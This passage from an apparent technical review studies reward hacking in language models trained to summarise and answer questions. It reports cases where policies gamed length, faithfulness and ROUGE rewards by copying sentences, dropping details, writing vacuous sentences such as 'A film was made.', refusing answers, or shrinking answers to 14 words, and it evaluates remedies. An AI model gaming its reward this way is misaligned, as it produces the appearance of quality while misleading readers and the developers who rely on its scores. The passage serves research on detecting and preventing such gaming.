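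A reward for the share of supported sentences usually favours deleting sentences over adding them. In the good summary of the water report, 8 of the 9 sentences passed. Deleting the one that failed, which combined information from pages 2 and 31, raises the share from 0.89 to 1. Adding nine safe sentences raises it only to 0.94 (17 of 18). One model trained on a faithfulness reward cut its answers from 74 words to 14.

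Some similarity metrics also favour short summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found a slight negative correlation between the length of a book summary and its BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference summary using numerical representations of the words in each. They used BERTScore only for evaluation, so the result suggests that training on it might encourage shorter summaries but doesn't show that a trained policy would produce them.

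| Reward | Predicted direction | Observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human preferences | Longer | Reddit posts: longer summaries, worth about 5 points of preference (Stiennon and colleagues) |
| Preferences judged against a length budget, with caps | Little change | Books: no significant effect of length on rated quality (Wu and colleagues) |
| ROUGE recall | Longer | Arithmetic only |
| ROUGE precision | Shorter | Arithmetic only |
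| ROUGE F1 | Longer until new matches become rare | Arithmetic only |
| Share of supported sentences | Shorter, sometimes padded | Answers cut from 74 words to 14 |
| BERTScore | Possibly shorter | Longer book summaries scored slightly lower, without training on the metric (Wu and colleagues) |
| Match with the source's topics | Unclear | News and science: early outputs up to five times the target, cause unknown (*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*) |
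| Closeness to a target length | Towards the target | Questions and dialogue: longer answers (Singhal and colleagues) |

### Does it happen with long documents?

The best evidence that developers can avoid length exploitation comes from Wu and colleagues, who built a system to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. It cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, summarised each passage, and then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one remained. Summaries were limited to 128 tokens for passages, 192 at the next level and 384 at all higher levels.

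Labellers comparing summaries of different lengths were told to imagine that each summary's budget equalled its actual length (100 tokens for a 100-token summary, for example), and to choose the one that made better use of its budget. The guidelines penalised trivial details as well as omissions. Under these rules, the researchers found that length had an insignificant effect on quality. Summaries did not often reach the length caps, so the caps alone probably do not explain the result.

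The study does not establish what happens when a summariser reads a whole long document. Reinforcement learning treated each small summary as a separate task with its own reward, so the policy's input was never more than one passage or a set of lower-level summaries, plus some earlier summaries for context. The study also applied the budget instruction, the rule against trivia and the caps together, so it cannot separate their effects.

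*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the usual setup, in which one model reads all the sources and writes one summary. A model with half a billion parameters summarised either sets of news articles, averaging 2.7 articles each, or sets of scientific abstracts. Its reward measured how well the summary's topics matched those of each source. In initial trials, some outputs reached five times the target length, and a penalty on the number of tokens controlled this growth.

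It is unclear whether this was length exploitation, because the researchers do not state which reward they used in those trials. They also tried a length term that counted sentences, which a policy could satisfy by writing a few very long ones. The topic reward gives no obvious incentive for length, because it extracts only five topics from a summary of any length. Small models also produce rambling text without any reward. The supervised version produced very long, repetitive or incoherent text in more than 3% of cases, compared with fewer than 0.2% for the versions trained with the topic reward and length penalty. Showing exploitation would require training with the topic reward alone and finding that length rises with the reward.

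It is reasonable to expect length exploitation in summarisers of long documents, but these two studies neither confirm nor rule it out. The main reason to expect it is that raters who have only skimmed a 40-page report may take a longer summary for a more complete one, and the reward model would learn the same mistake. This is an inference from the experiments on short texts.

### Changing what raters judge

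Rating summaries against a length budget addresses length exploitation when ratings are collected, before a reward model is trained. The padded summary of the water report uses 400 words to report one finding. A rater who considers what 400 words could have covered will mark it down, but one who only asks which summary contains more may not.

The first drawback is that existing comparisons can't be used, because raters were answering a different question when they made them. The new question is also harder, since raters need some idea of what a good summary of each length would contain, and for a long report that requires knowing the report. Anyone can see that the padded summary repeats its headline, but only a rater who knows what is on page 31 can point out that there was room for the caveat.

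Budget rating also doesn't determine how long a summary should be. If a 100-word summary and a 300-word one both use their budgets well, the reward doesn't favour either. Wu and colleagues controlled length separately, by aiming to compress the text five- to tenfold at each step and by setting the caps.

### Penalising length during training

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token, so the policy maximises $r - \alpha L$. This removes the linear correlation between reward and length if

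$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, L)}{\text{Var}(L)}.$$

Both quantities change as the policy changes, so a coefficient that was right at the start may be wrong a thousand steps later. Chen and colleagues tuned a constant $\alpha$ on a chat task, which improved quality at a given length, though less than their own method did.

Singhal and colleagues had less success with a length penalty scaled to the spread of rewards in recent batches. The reward did not rise on either question-answering task. In dialogue, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred them to the unpenalised policy's answers only 44% of the time. Tripling the KL coefficient instead cut web answers from 230 tokens to 120 but did not shorten dialogue answers. The shorter web answers won 45% of comparisons.

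A target-length reward penalises deviation in both directions. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* used

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L^* - L|}{L^*}\right),$$

where the target $L^*$ came from a small validation set. The reward is 1 at the target and 0.61 at half of it. At twice the target it falls to 0.37, exactly what an empty summary would earn. Far above the target the curve is almost flat, so shortening a summary from five times the target to four gains only 0.03. A policy that has already run away therefore receives a weak pull back, unless the rest of the reward is nearly constant. The other weakness is the target itself. A single value for a whole dataset asks for the same length whether a source has one finding or twelve.

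### Removing length from the reward model

A penalty corrects a biased score after the fact. Chen and colleagues instead trained the reward model to keep length and quality apart. Their model has two output layers, or heads, on the same network. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which response people preferred. A second loss, computed over each batch, is

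$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Minimising it pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both extra losses, and the researchers prevent this by fixing the scale of the weights. After training they discard the length head and use $r^Q$ alone as the reward.

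On a set of assistant conversations, a rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The overall loss was small because accuracy fell from 87% to 82% when the preferred response was the longer one but rose from 39% to 45% when it was the shorter one. The latter figure is still worse than guessing, so zero correlation across a batch evidently does not make a reward model fair to short responses. The policies did improve, however: eight students compared responses of similar length and preferred those of policies trained with the two-headed model, by a margin that grew with length.

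Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that such methods assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. They then train a small network to predict the reward from response length alone, which gives the bias as a curve. Finally, they train the reward model to keep predicting preferences while its scores become uncorrelated with that curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve follows the bias as it changes.

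The fitted curve rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly at the end. If reward models for summaries have a similar curve, a penalty tuned on short summaries would overcorrect on long ones, because it would keep increasing after the bias had stopped growing. The experiments used assistant conversations, with DPO and best-of-N instead of PPO, so they don't justify applying the curve itself to summaries of several hundred words.

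This method also lowers accuracy on pairs where the longer response won and raises it on the others, with a slight loss overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss is harmless because a model could score 100% on the first group by ranking on length alone. But some of those longer responses won because they were more complete, so the lost accuracy may not all have come from a length shortcut.

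### Changing the training pairs

Another approach changes the reward model's training data rather than its design. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on technical questions, where answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model, and simulated annotators preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On web questions, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. In dialogue, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

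Adding pairs destroys less information than discarding them. The same team labelled rejected answers as better than good answers to other questions. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly only by assessing whether the answer fits the question. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three tasks, with no loss of accuracy. The effect on the trained policies was less consistent. Web answers became much shorter at about equal quality, while dialogue answers became longer and worse. For summaries, the equivalent pairs would rank a weak summary of the right document above a fluent summary of the wrong one. These pairs are easy to make, but they don't train the reward model to penalise padding, because padding is usually on topic.

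Counterfactual pairs target length by changing one thing at a time. Starting from the good summary of the water report, a developer could restate the leakage figure twice more and label the shorter version as better. Deleting the caveat from page 31 would give a second pair, with the longer version labelled as better. Across these pairs, only content predicts which summary is labelled better. Zhao and colleagues describe a method of this general kind, called RRM, which uses a causal framework to generate additional pairs and balance the data. Making the edits requires someone who knows which sentences matter, and a reward model may learn to recognise the editing style instead of the padding.

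### When the longer summary is better

Some documents need longer summaries, which is a problem for every remedy that makes the reward independent of length. Suppose true quality is $cL + u$, where $L is the summary's length, $cL$ is the real benefit of extra coverage, and $u$ is unrelated to length. A quality score uncorrelated with length can include $u$ but not $cL$, so the developer removes a real part of quality along with the bias. Human comparisons alone cannot show how much of the removed length effect was quality and how much was bias.

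Stiennon and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they applied policies trained on Reddit posts to news articles without further training. The summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. Ratings rose with length, which suggests that the limit suited to short posts was too tight for articles and that the policies would have done better by writing more.

One response is to make the length correction depend on the request. Zhao and colleagues mention a method called ALBM, in which a separate component analyses the prompt and adjusts the weight given to length. In summarisation, this component would also have to examine the source, because "summarise this report" is the same request for a 5-page memo and a 40-page audit. A fixed compression ratio is too crude a substitute. At one word in ten, the 18,000-word water report would get a 1,800-word summary, when 180 words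 were enough for its main finding and the reason to doubt it. An audit of the same size with a dozen unrelated findings would need more than 180. The component therefore has to judge how much in the document matters, and any error in that judgement becomes part of the proxy reward.

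## Copying, omission and empty sentences under faithfulness rewards

Developers use faithfulness rewards to discourage a summariser from inventing things. A policy can raise such a reward by making its sentences more accurate, but it can more easily copy sentences from the source, leave out whatever is hard to support, or write sentences so empty that they need no support. The most thorough experiment on all three shortcuts concerns question answering. Copying and omission have also occurred in summarisation studies, though with short sources and not under every faithfulness reward.

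### How a checker scores a sentence

A support checker is typically a language model trained on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. It outputs the probability that the source supports a summary sentence, and the sentence passes if that probability reaches a threshold such as 0.5. The faithfulness reward $R$ is the share of sentences that pass.

A sentence copied from the source passes a faithfulness check almost automatically, because the source contains the same words. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more, and authored otherwise. In answers that the model Qwen3.5-9B wrote from short passages, their checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. For every model and set of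 questions they examined, it rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

The checker's preference for copied sentences is partly justified, because copying does avoid errors. In a corpus of 131,087 sentences with human labels, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, against 1.9% of copied ones. The checker also favours near-copies. Among authored sentences with some content, it accepted 91% of the third that stayed closest to a passage's wording and 75% of the third that strayed farthest.

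### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a summary has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that pass, $s_a$ the share of authored sentences that pass, and $\rho = n_c/n$ the share of sentences that are copied. Counting the passes in each group gives

$$R = \frac{n_c\, s_c + (n-n_c)\, s_a}{n} = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With $s_a = 0.80$ and $s_c = 0.95$, a summariser that copies 40% of its sentences has a reward of $0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.86$. Copying 70% raises the reward to 0.905, although the sentences it writes itself fail as often as before. To reach 0.905 without extra copying, it would have to raise $s_a$ to 0.875 by cutting its own failure rate from 20% to 12.5%, which is much harder to learn than copying three more sentences in ten.

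Selection alone is enough to increase copying. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from an untrained model, copying rose for every model and every set of questions.

The formula treats $s_a$ as the genuine part of the reward, but a policy can inflate that too, by deleting its unsupported sentences or adding empty ones that no checker will reject, such as "The report discusses several matters". When $s_a$ rises, an auditor therefore still has to check how long the summaries are and whether they contain any real information.

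### One reward, several exploits

Pham and colleagues trained models on long-form question answering, not summarisation. Each model answers a question using one to five retrieved passages. The 3,689 training questions came from ASQA, a collection of factual questions that need long answers, and the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a corpus for studying unsupported claims. Three more collections (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA) were used only for testing. The study tested four models on all five collections, giving 20 combinations. The models were Qwen3.5 with 9 and 4 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion.

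Since $R$ can rise through gaming as well as honest gains, the researchers also used other measures. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged how many authored sentences the passages failed to support. A second checker, never used in training, counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. The researchers also recorded copy share, length, refusals to answer and the proportion of vacuous sentences, meaning those the checker accepts with only the question as evidence. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous when the question is about a song.

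These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Everything except the word count is on a scale of 0 to 100. Exact match measures how many of the known correct short answers appear in the text.

| | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copy penalty | DPO | DPO, copy-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 90.4 |
| Copy share | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 | 53.4 | 44.9 |
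| Words | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 | 55.7 | 59.7 |
| Vacuous | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got worse. They became much shorter, and 81% contained no authored sentence. Exact match fell by 18 points.

The same reward led Llama-3.1-8B to a different exploit. Its copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." This earned a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5. Without a KL penalty, all answers whose sentences pass score equally under $R$, so the reward does not determine which exploit a run settles on. The models' initial behaviour did not predict it either, since Llama had copied more than Qwen before training.

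The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Results for the other models varied. Averaged over the five collections, the smaller Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 5% to 44%, while the smaller Llama model refused slightly less often and its copy share rose from 40 to 49.

The copy penalty subtracted $\lambda$ times the copy share from the reward, with $\lambda$ set to the model's own gap $s_c - s_a$, so that copying a sentence no longer increased the reward. Copying fell sharply, and the model declined 64.5% of the questions. The vacuous share rose almost in step with refusals, which suggests that the checker usually accepted claims that the passages lacked the answer. These claims were often wrong, as 47% of the refusals under this penalty, across all models and collections, concerned questions that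 the passages answered at least in part.

Balancing the training data did not remove the incentive to copy either. Copying still rose by 6 points in the copy-matched version of DPO, where the two answers in each pair differed by at most 2 points in copy share. Preferring the better-supported answer was evidently enough to shift the model towards the passages' wording.

These results show that each penalty can replace one exploit with another, but not that it does so at every setting. The team ran each penalised policy once per model, with one value of $\beta$ (0.04) and one rule for $\lambda$. They argue that no larger $\beta$ would solve the problem, because at any $\beta$ the closed-form optimum favours whatever raises $R$. A larger $\beta$ might still reduce gaming to a tolerable level, along with a smaller genuine gain.

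### Paying only for the model's own sentences

GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same signal. Suppose it compares two answers of three sentences each. In the first, all three sentences pass the faithfulness check, but one is copied. In the second, two sentences in the model's own words pass and the third fails. The rewards are 1 and 0.67, so training makes the first answer more likely, including its copied sentence, and the second less likely, including its two good sentences.

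Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in answers from untrained models. Excluding sentences from answers that scored exactly average, GRPO would reinforce 72% of copied sentences, 59% of vacuous ones and 76% of those that were authored, informative and supported. It would penalise most unsupported sentences but barely distinguish copying from good writing.

Their remedy, authored-sentence credit, gives each sentence its own reward $r_s$. A copied or vacuous sentence earns zero. Any other sentence to which the checker assigns probability $p$ earns

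$$r_s = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\},$$

which is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The method then subtracts the mean credit of all sentences in the group of sampled answers and divides by their standard deviation. In the example above, with the checker certain of every sentence that passes, the four good sentences each get a signal of +0.71, whichever answer they belong to. The copied sentence and the unsupported one both get −1.41.

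In all 20 combinations of model and collection, the authored error rate fell, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose, by a median of 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five collections, the error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, copy share fell from 28 to 22, and answers grew from 97 words to 109. The researchers counted a result as gamed if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if length fell below 85% of the base model's. None of the new method's results met this definition, but 55 of the 60 results for the three alternatives did. The alternatives were the KL penalty, the copy penalty and a reward that scored single sentences without testing for copying or emptiness. The single-sentence reward led to more copying than the base model in every case, so scoring sentences individually is not enough by itself to prevent gaming.

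Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. On ELI5 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they judged 33.2% of the base model's authored sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a drop of about 25%. Gemma's figures for the same model and collection imply a drop of 38%. The annotators saw only one sentence per answer, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

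The benefit to readers is less clear. Two AI judges rated the new answers about level with the base model's, at 51% and 49%. Human annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the base model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, none of the alternatives beat the base model with either judge. Ranking the four trained methods by $R$ would have put authored-sentence credit third.

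A policy could exploit two gaps in the method. First, the copy test matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Trained models generally did not exploit this, writing fewer near-copies than the base model in 17 of the 20 combinations, but longer training might change that. Second, the credit ignores importance. In one published example, the trained model ended its answer to a question about the tax rate on California lottery winnings with a sentence about how jackpot winners can choose to receive their money. That sentence is authored, informative and supported, so it can earn full credit without answering the question.

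Declining to answer receives no reward, even when declining is correct. The trained models therefore answered many questions that the base model had rightly refused, and on those questions the judge preferred the refusal. The largest models had 9 billion parameters, and every test depends on the quality of the checker.

### From answers to summaries

The formula for $R$ has no term for a question, so it applies unchanged to summaries. According to the formula, a summariser can gain by copying whenever copied sentences pass more often than sentences it writes itself, and in summarisation they do. *FEQA* (2020) reports that extractive summarisers, which copy sentences from the document, are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as models move further from the source's wording. Giving one signal to a whole text also causes the same problem in summarisation.

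Other parts of the experiment have no direct counterpart in summarisation. Refusals should matter less, because a summariser always has something to summarise. Their nearest equivalent is bland sentences. In the experiment, answers that had lost their content showed up in the exact-match scores. A summary has no list of correct short answers to compare with, so omissions are harder to notice.

The test for vacuous sentences needs the most rethinking because a summary usually doesn't answer a particular question. A developer could instead show the checker only the document's title. If the water company's report were titled "Audit of leakage", the test would identify "The report examines leakage" as vacuous. But if the title were "Leakage down by a fifth", the test would give no credit to a sentence stating the main finding.

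Giving copied sentences no credit is also harsher in summarisation, because choosing the right sentence from 40 pages is a large part of the work, even if the summariser then copies it word for word.

### Copying in trained summarisers

Policies can also learn to copy when the reward comes from human preferences instead of a support checker. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter model on 60,000 human judgements, each choosing the best of four summaries. The sources were Reddit posts and news articles, cut to 500 tokens. Despite a KL penalty in training, the policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

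Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, against 8 and 19 for a supervised summariser that mostly paraphrased. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labellers preferred the copying policy to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The opening of a Reddit post is unlikely to be its best summary in most cases, so the preferences probably reflect the labellers' shortcut as well as real quality.

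When the same training began from the supervised summariser, the policies copied whole sentences much less often, only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. This is the expected effect of the KL penalty when the reference policy rarely copies. But the gain in accuracy disappeared too, with only 11 of 30 summaries accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. The penalty kept the policies paraphrasing, and the reward did little to make the paraphrases more accurate.

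To separate copying from better writing, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a control. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much the reference summary borrowed from the source, and trained one summariser on each group with no other attempt to improve faithfulness. Annotators then judged 200 summaries from each. On Gigaword, a collection that pairs the first sentence of a news story with its headline, the figures were:

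| Summariser | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on least extractive quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Trained on most extractive quarter | 87% | 89% |
| Trained on all data | 76% | 83% |

Choosing more extractive training data raised faithfulness by 17 points. Ladhak and colleagues joined the four results into a curve and proposed counting a new method as an improvement only if it lies above the curve, meaning it is more faithful than a control that copies as much of the source. Two published methods for improving faithfulness, which drop or mask unreliable training data, fell below the curve on Gigaword. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from copying more of the source.

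Their own results support a milder conclusion. Loss truncation, one of the two methods, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, while borrowing rose by 3.4 points. On the curve, that much extra borrowing accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 3.9-point gain in faithfulness. Most of the gain over the ordinary summariser must therefore come from something else, although the control trained on extractive data does as well without loss truncation. With 200 summaries per system, differences of a point or two may also be noise.

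Summaries can copy less without becoming less faithful. When the researchers used human judgements to choose the least extractive faithful summary from the four controls, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and only 64% of their words came from the source. An automatic selector did less well, but its summaries still copied less than the ordinary summariser's and were slightly more faithful. The sources averaged only about 30 words on Gigaword and at most 92 on the other collection, so these figures may not hold for long documents.

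### An entailment reward that mostly worked

The strongest counterexample comes from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained summarisers with up to 11 billion parameters on BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the whole summary, combined with a KL penalty. With the weaker penalty, the results for the largest model were:

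| | Supervised | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Human raters find it fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Human raters find it salient | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The entailment model was far too lenient, but its pass rate rose by 31 points and the human rating by 29, so nearly the whole gain was real. Verbatim copying hardly increased, with a measure close to the average length of copied passages rising from 0.79 to 0.98.

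One likely reason is that the supervised summariser had learned to add many unsupported facts. The dataset uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary and removes it from the source, so the summary often contains facts that the rest of the article does not. Raters found only 24% of these reference summaries fully supported. The policy could therefore gain a lot of reward by no longer adding such facts, while a modern summariser with fewer errors can gain less from real improvements in faithfulness. Copying was also rare in the reference policy, so the KL penalty for it was high.

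Roit and colleagues found omissions when they examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as when, where or why something happened. One early summary reported that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The later version mentioned the arrests and the death but not the suspicion of manslaughter. In 13 cases, the policy replaced a detail with something vaguer. For example, an early summary said two astronauts had "landed in Florida", and the later version said they had "returned to Earth".

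Only some of these changes are gaming. A summary should leave out claims that the article does not support, and raters found the shorter summaries more salient and concise. But the entailment reward gives no credit for including a supported detail, so training also pushes the model to drop details that readers need.

With a stronger KL penalty, the smallest model (220 million parameters) cut its summaries to half the length of the references. The larger models' summaries barely changed in length at the same settings, and Roit and colleagues suggest that greater capacity prevents this kind of gaming. Size was not sufficient in the Qwen results, where a 9-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty cut its answers to 14 words.

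Some errors persisted because the entailment model missed them and the reward therefore did not penalise them. One summary, for example, correctly called a man the Irish Ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The model accepted most additions of this kind, perhaps because its own training data contained the facts.

### Alternatives, and the evidence on longer sources

A developer can also train against unfaithful phrases directly, without a reward for the whole summary. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise news articles and dialogues, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words. Their most effective method lowers the probability of each marked word by adding $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. Summaries without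 marked words serve as ordinary training examples.

This approach does not penalise a correct sentence when an error follows it. It may still encourage copying, as selecting the best of eight answers did in the question-answering experiment, because copied summaries are likely to be more common among the error-free ones.

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) makes copying visible by having a language model first write a plan for each sentence, which names the source sentences to use and whether to extract, paraphrase, compress or merge them. When the task was to summarise several news articles at once, this raised a measure of citation quality from 64 to 94 and left overlap with the reference summaries almost unchanged. The method uses prompts and involves no reward. For the water report, the plan would record that one sentence merges a finding from page 2 with a caveat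 from page 31, so a checker could test the sentence against both pages together.

The claim that faithfulness rewards cause copying and omission in long-document summarisers is an inference, because none of the training experiments described here used documents of several thousand words. The incentive should be at least as strong with long documents. A 40-page report offers more sentences to copy, often including an executive summary, and the reward does not fall when a summary leaves out parts of the report.

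### When quotation is right

Readers sometimes need a summary to copy the source's exact words. A court order that requires payment "within 28 days of service" doesn't mean the same as one that requires it within a month. A summary of a patient's record should give the dose exactly as the doctor wrote it. Paraphrasing such texts risks changing their meaning and may have no benefit, so authored-sentence credit would reward the summariser for rewording what it should copy.

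Pham and colleagues accept this point. They say plain faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim quotation for applications that prefer it, and they mention a recent method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. But their results suggest that the plain reward is not enough even for this purpose. The policy that copied most gave far fewer correct answers than the base model, because $R$ rewards copying any sentence, whether or not it is useful.

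A copied sentence can also mislead. A court judgment may set out the claimant's case, including the sentence "The surgeon ignored the scan", and then reject it. If a summary copies that sentence without the rejection, the sentence matches the source exactly and passes the faithfulness checker, but a reader will take it for the court's finding.

A better reward for these texts would score quotations separately. The summariser would put them in quotation marks with a page reference, a program would confirm that they match the source, and the quotation score would cover whether they were the right passages to quote and whether their context was clear. Authored-sentence credit could then apply to the rest of the summary. In the water report, the auditor's sentence about the change of measurement would be excellent to quote, but it would receive no credit if the reward counted only authored sentences.

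## Gaming overlap scores, AI judges and downstream-task rewards

Overlap scores, AI judges and downstream-task rewards can each be gamed in different ways. With a downstream-task reward, it can be hard to tell whether a model has gamed the reward or improved its summaries.

### What ROUGE rewards

Suppose the human-written reference for the water report is "Leakage fell by a fifth, but much of the fall may reflect a new method." Three summaries compete:

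- Paraphrase: "Reported leakage dropped 20%, perhaps because the company measured it differently."
- Fragment: "Leakage fell by a fifth."
- Padded: "Leakage fell by a fifth. The fall of a fifth is good news, and the company may be proud of the new figure."

The reference has 15 words. The middle columns give ROUGE-1, and the last averages the F1 scores of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average F1 |
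|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 11 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fragment | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Padded | 23 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Only the paraphrase mentions the reason for doubt, yet it has the lowest score in every scoring column. The padded summary's second sentence adds six matches: "the", "fall", "of", "a", "may" and "new". The words "may" and "new" count as matches even though they are used to cast doubt on the figure in the reference and to celebrate it in the padded summary.

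During training, the policy does not see the reference for the document it is summarising, so it cannot copy that reference, but it can learn the wording that references of that kind usually contain. ROUGE also gives no extra credit for improving on the reference, because a summary gets the maximum score of 1 by matching it. This matters when the references are mediocre. On Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time.

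When the same researchers used ROUGE instead of a reward model to select summaries in best-of-N sampling, human preference for the selected summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the pairs from that policy. This is probably because matching wording shows that a weak summariser has at least found the right subject, but mostly reflects style when both summaries are good.

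Stiennon and colleagues cite Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), who had observed that optimising ROUGE does not reliably improve summary quality. They also cite Böhm and colleagues (2019), who learned a reward from 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and used it to train a policy that people preferred to one trained on ROUGE. All of these studies summarised short documents.

### A ROUGE reward on long documents

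Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, put ROUGE into a reward for long documents and then reported ROUGE among their results. Their 5,149 documents include academic papers and financial and medical reports, average about 25,000 tokens and contain images. The reward was

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{keyword}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{image}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{length}}.$$

The keyword term compares the summary's keywords with important entities and relations that a program extracts from the source. The image term measures how closely parts of the summary match captions of the document's images, and the length term discourages very long output.

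The researchers recognised that a higher ROUGE score might only show that the model had fitted its reward. They therefore kept two kinds of measure out of training: ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a comparison of the factual claims in the summary and the reference. For a 7-billion-parameter model, adding reinforcement learning to ordinary supervised training had these effects:

| | Supervised | With GRPO | Part of the reward |
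|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Yes |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Image alignment | 0.72 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Reference claims recovered | 0.46 | 0.54 | No |
| Summary claims found in reference | 0.69 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT-4o, overall (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 4.07 | No |
| GPT-5, overall (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.61 | No |

The separate measures rose along with the reward, so there is no sign of overoptimisation. The ROUGE term probably had little influence anyway, because the average of the three ROUGE scores rose by about 0.06, which at a weight of 0.15 adds less than 0.01 to the reward.

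However, the separate measures are less independent than they look. The claim comparison uses the reference instead of the source, so a summary that resembles the reference scores well on both ROUGE and claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and GPT-4o was one of three models that approved them, so GPT-5 is the most independent judge. The rating it gave rose by only 0.2 points. Human annotators rated the references but not the trained model's summaries. They found 88.5% of 200 sampled claims fully supported by the source, and a ROUGE reward gives equal credit for matching the claims that were not.

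The full version of the method also gave extra weight to keywords and image descriptions during supervised training. Compared with the GRPO column above, this raised ROUGE-1 to 0.51 and image alignment to 0.87, while GPT-5's overall rating fell to 2.58. The 0.03 drop may be noise, but the further gains in the rewarded scores did not improve GPT-5's rating.

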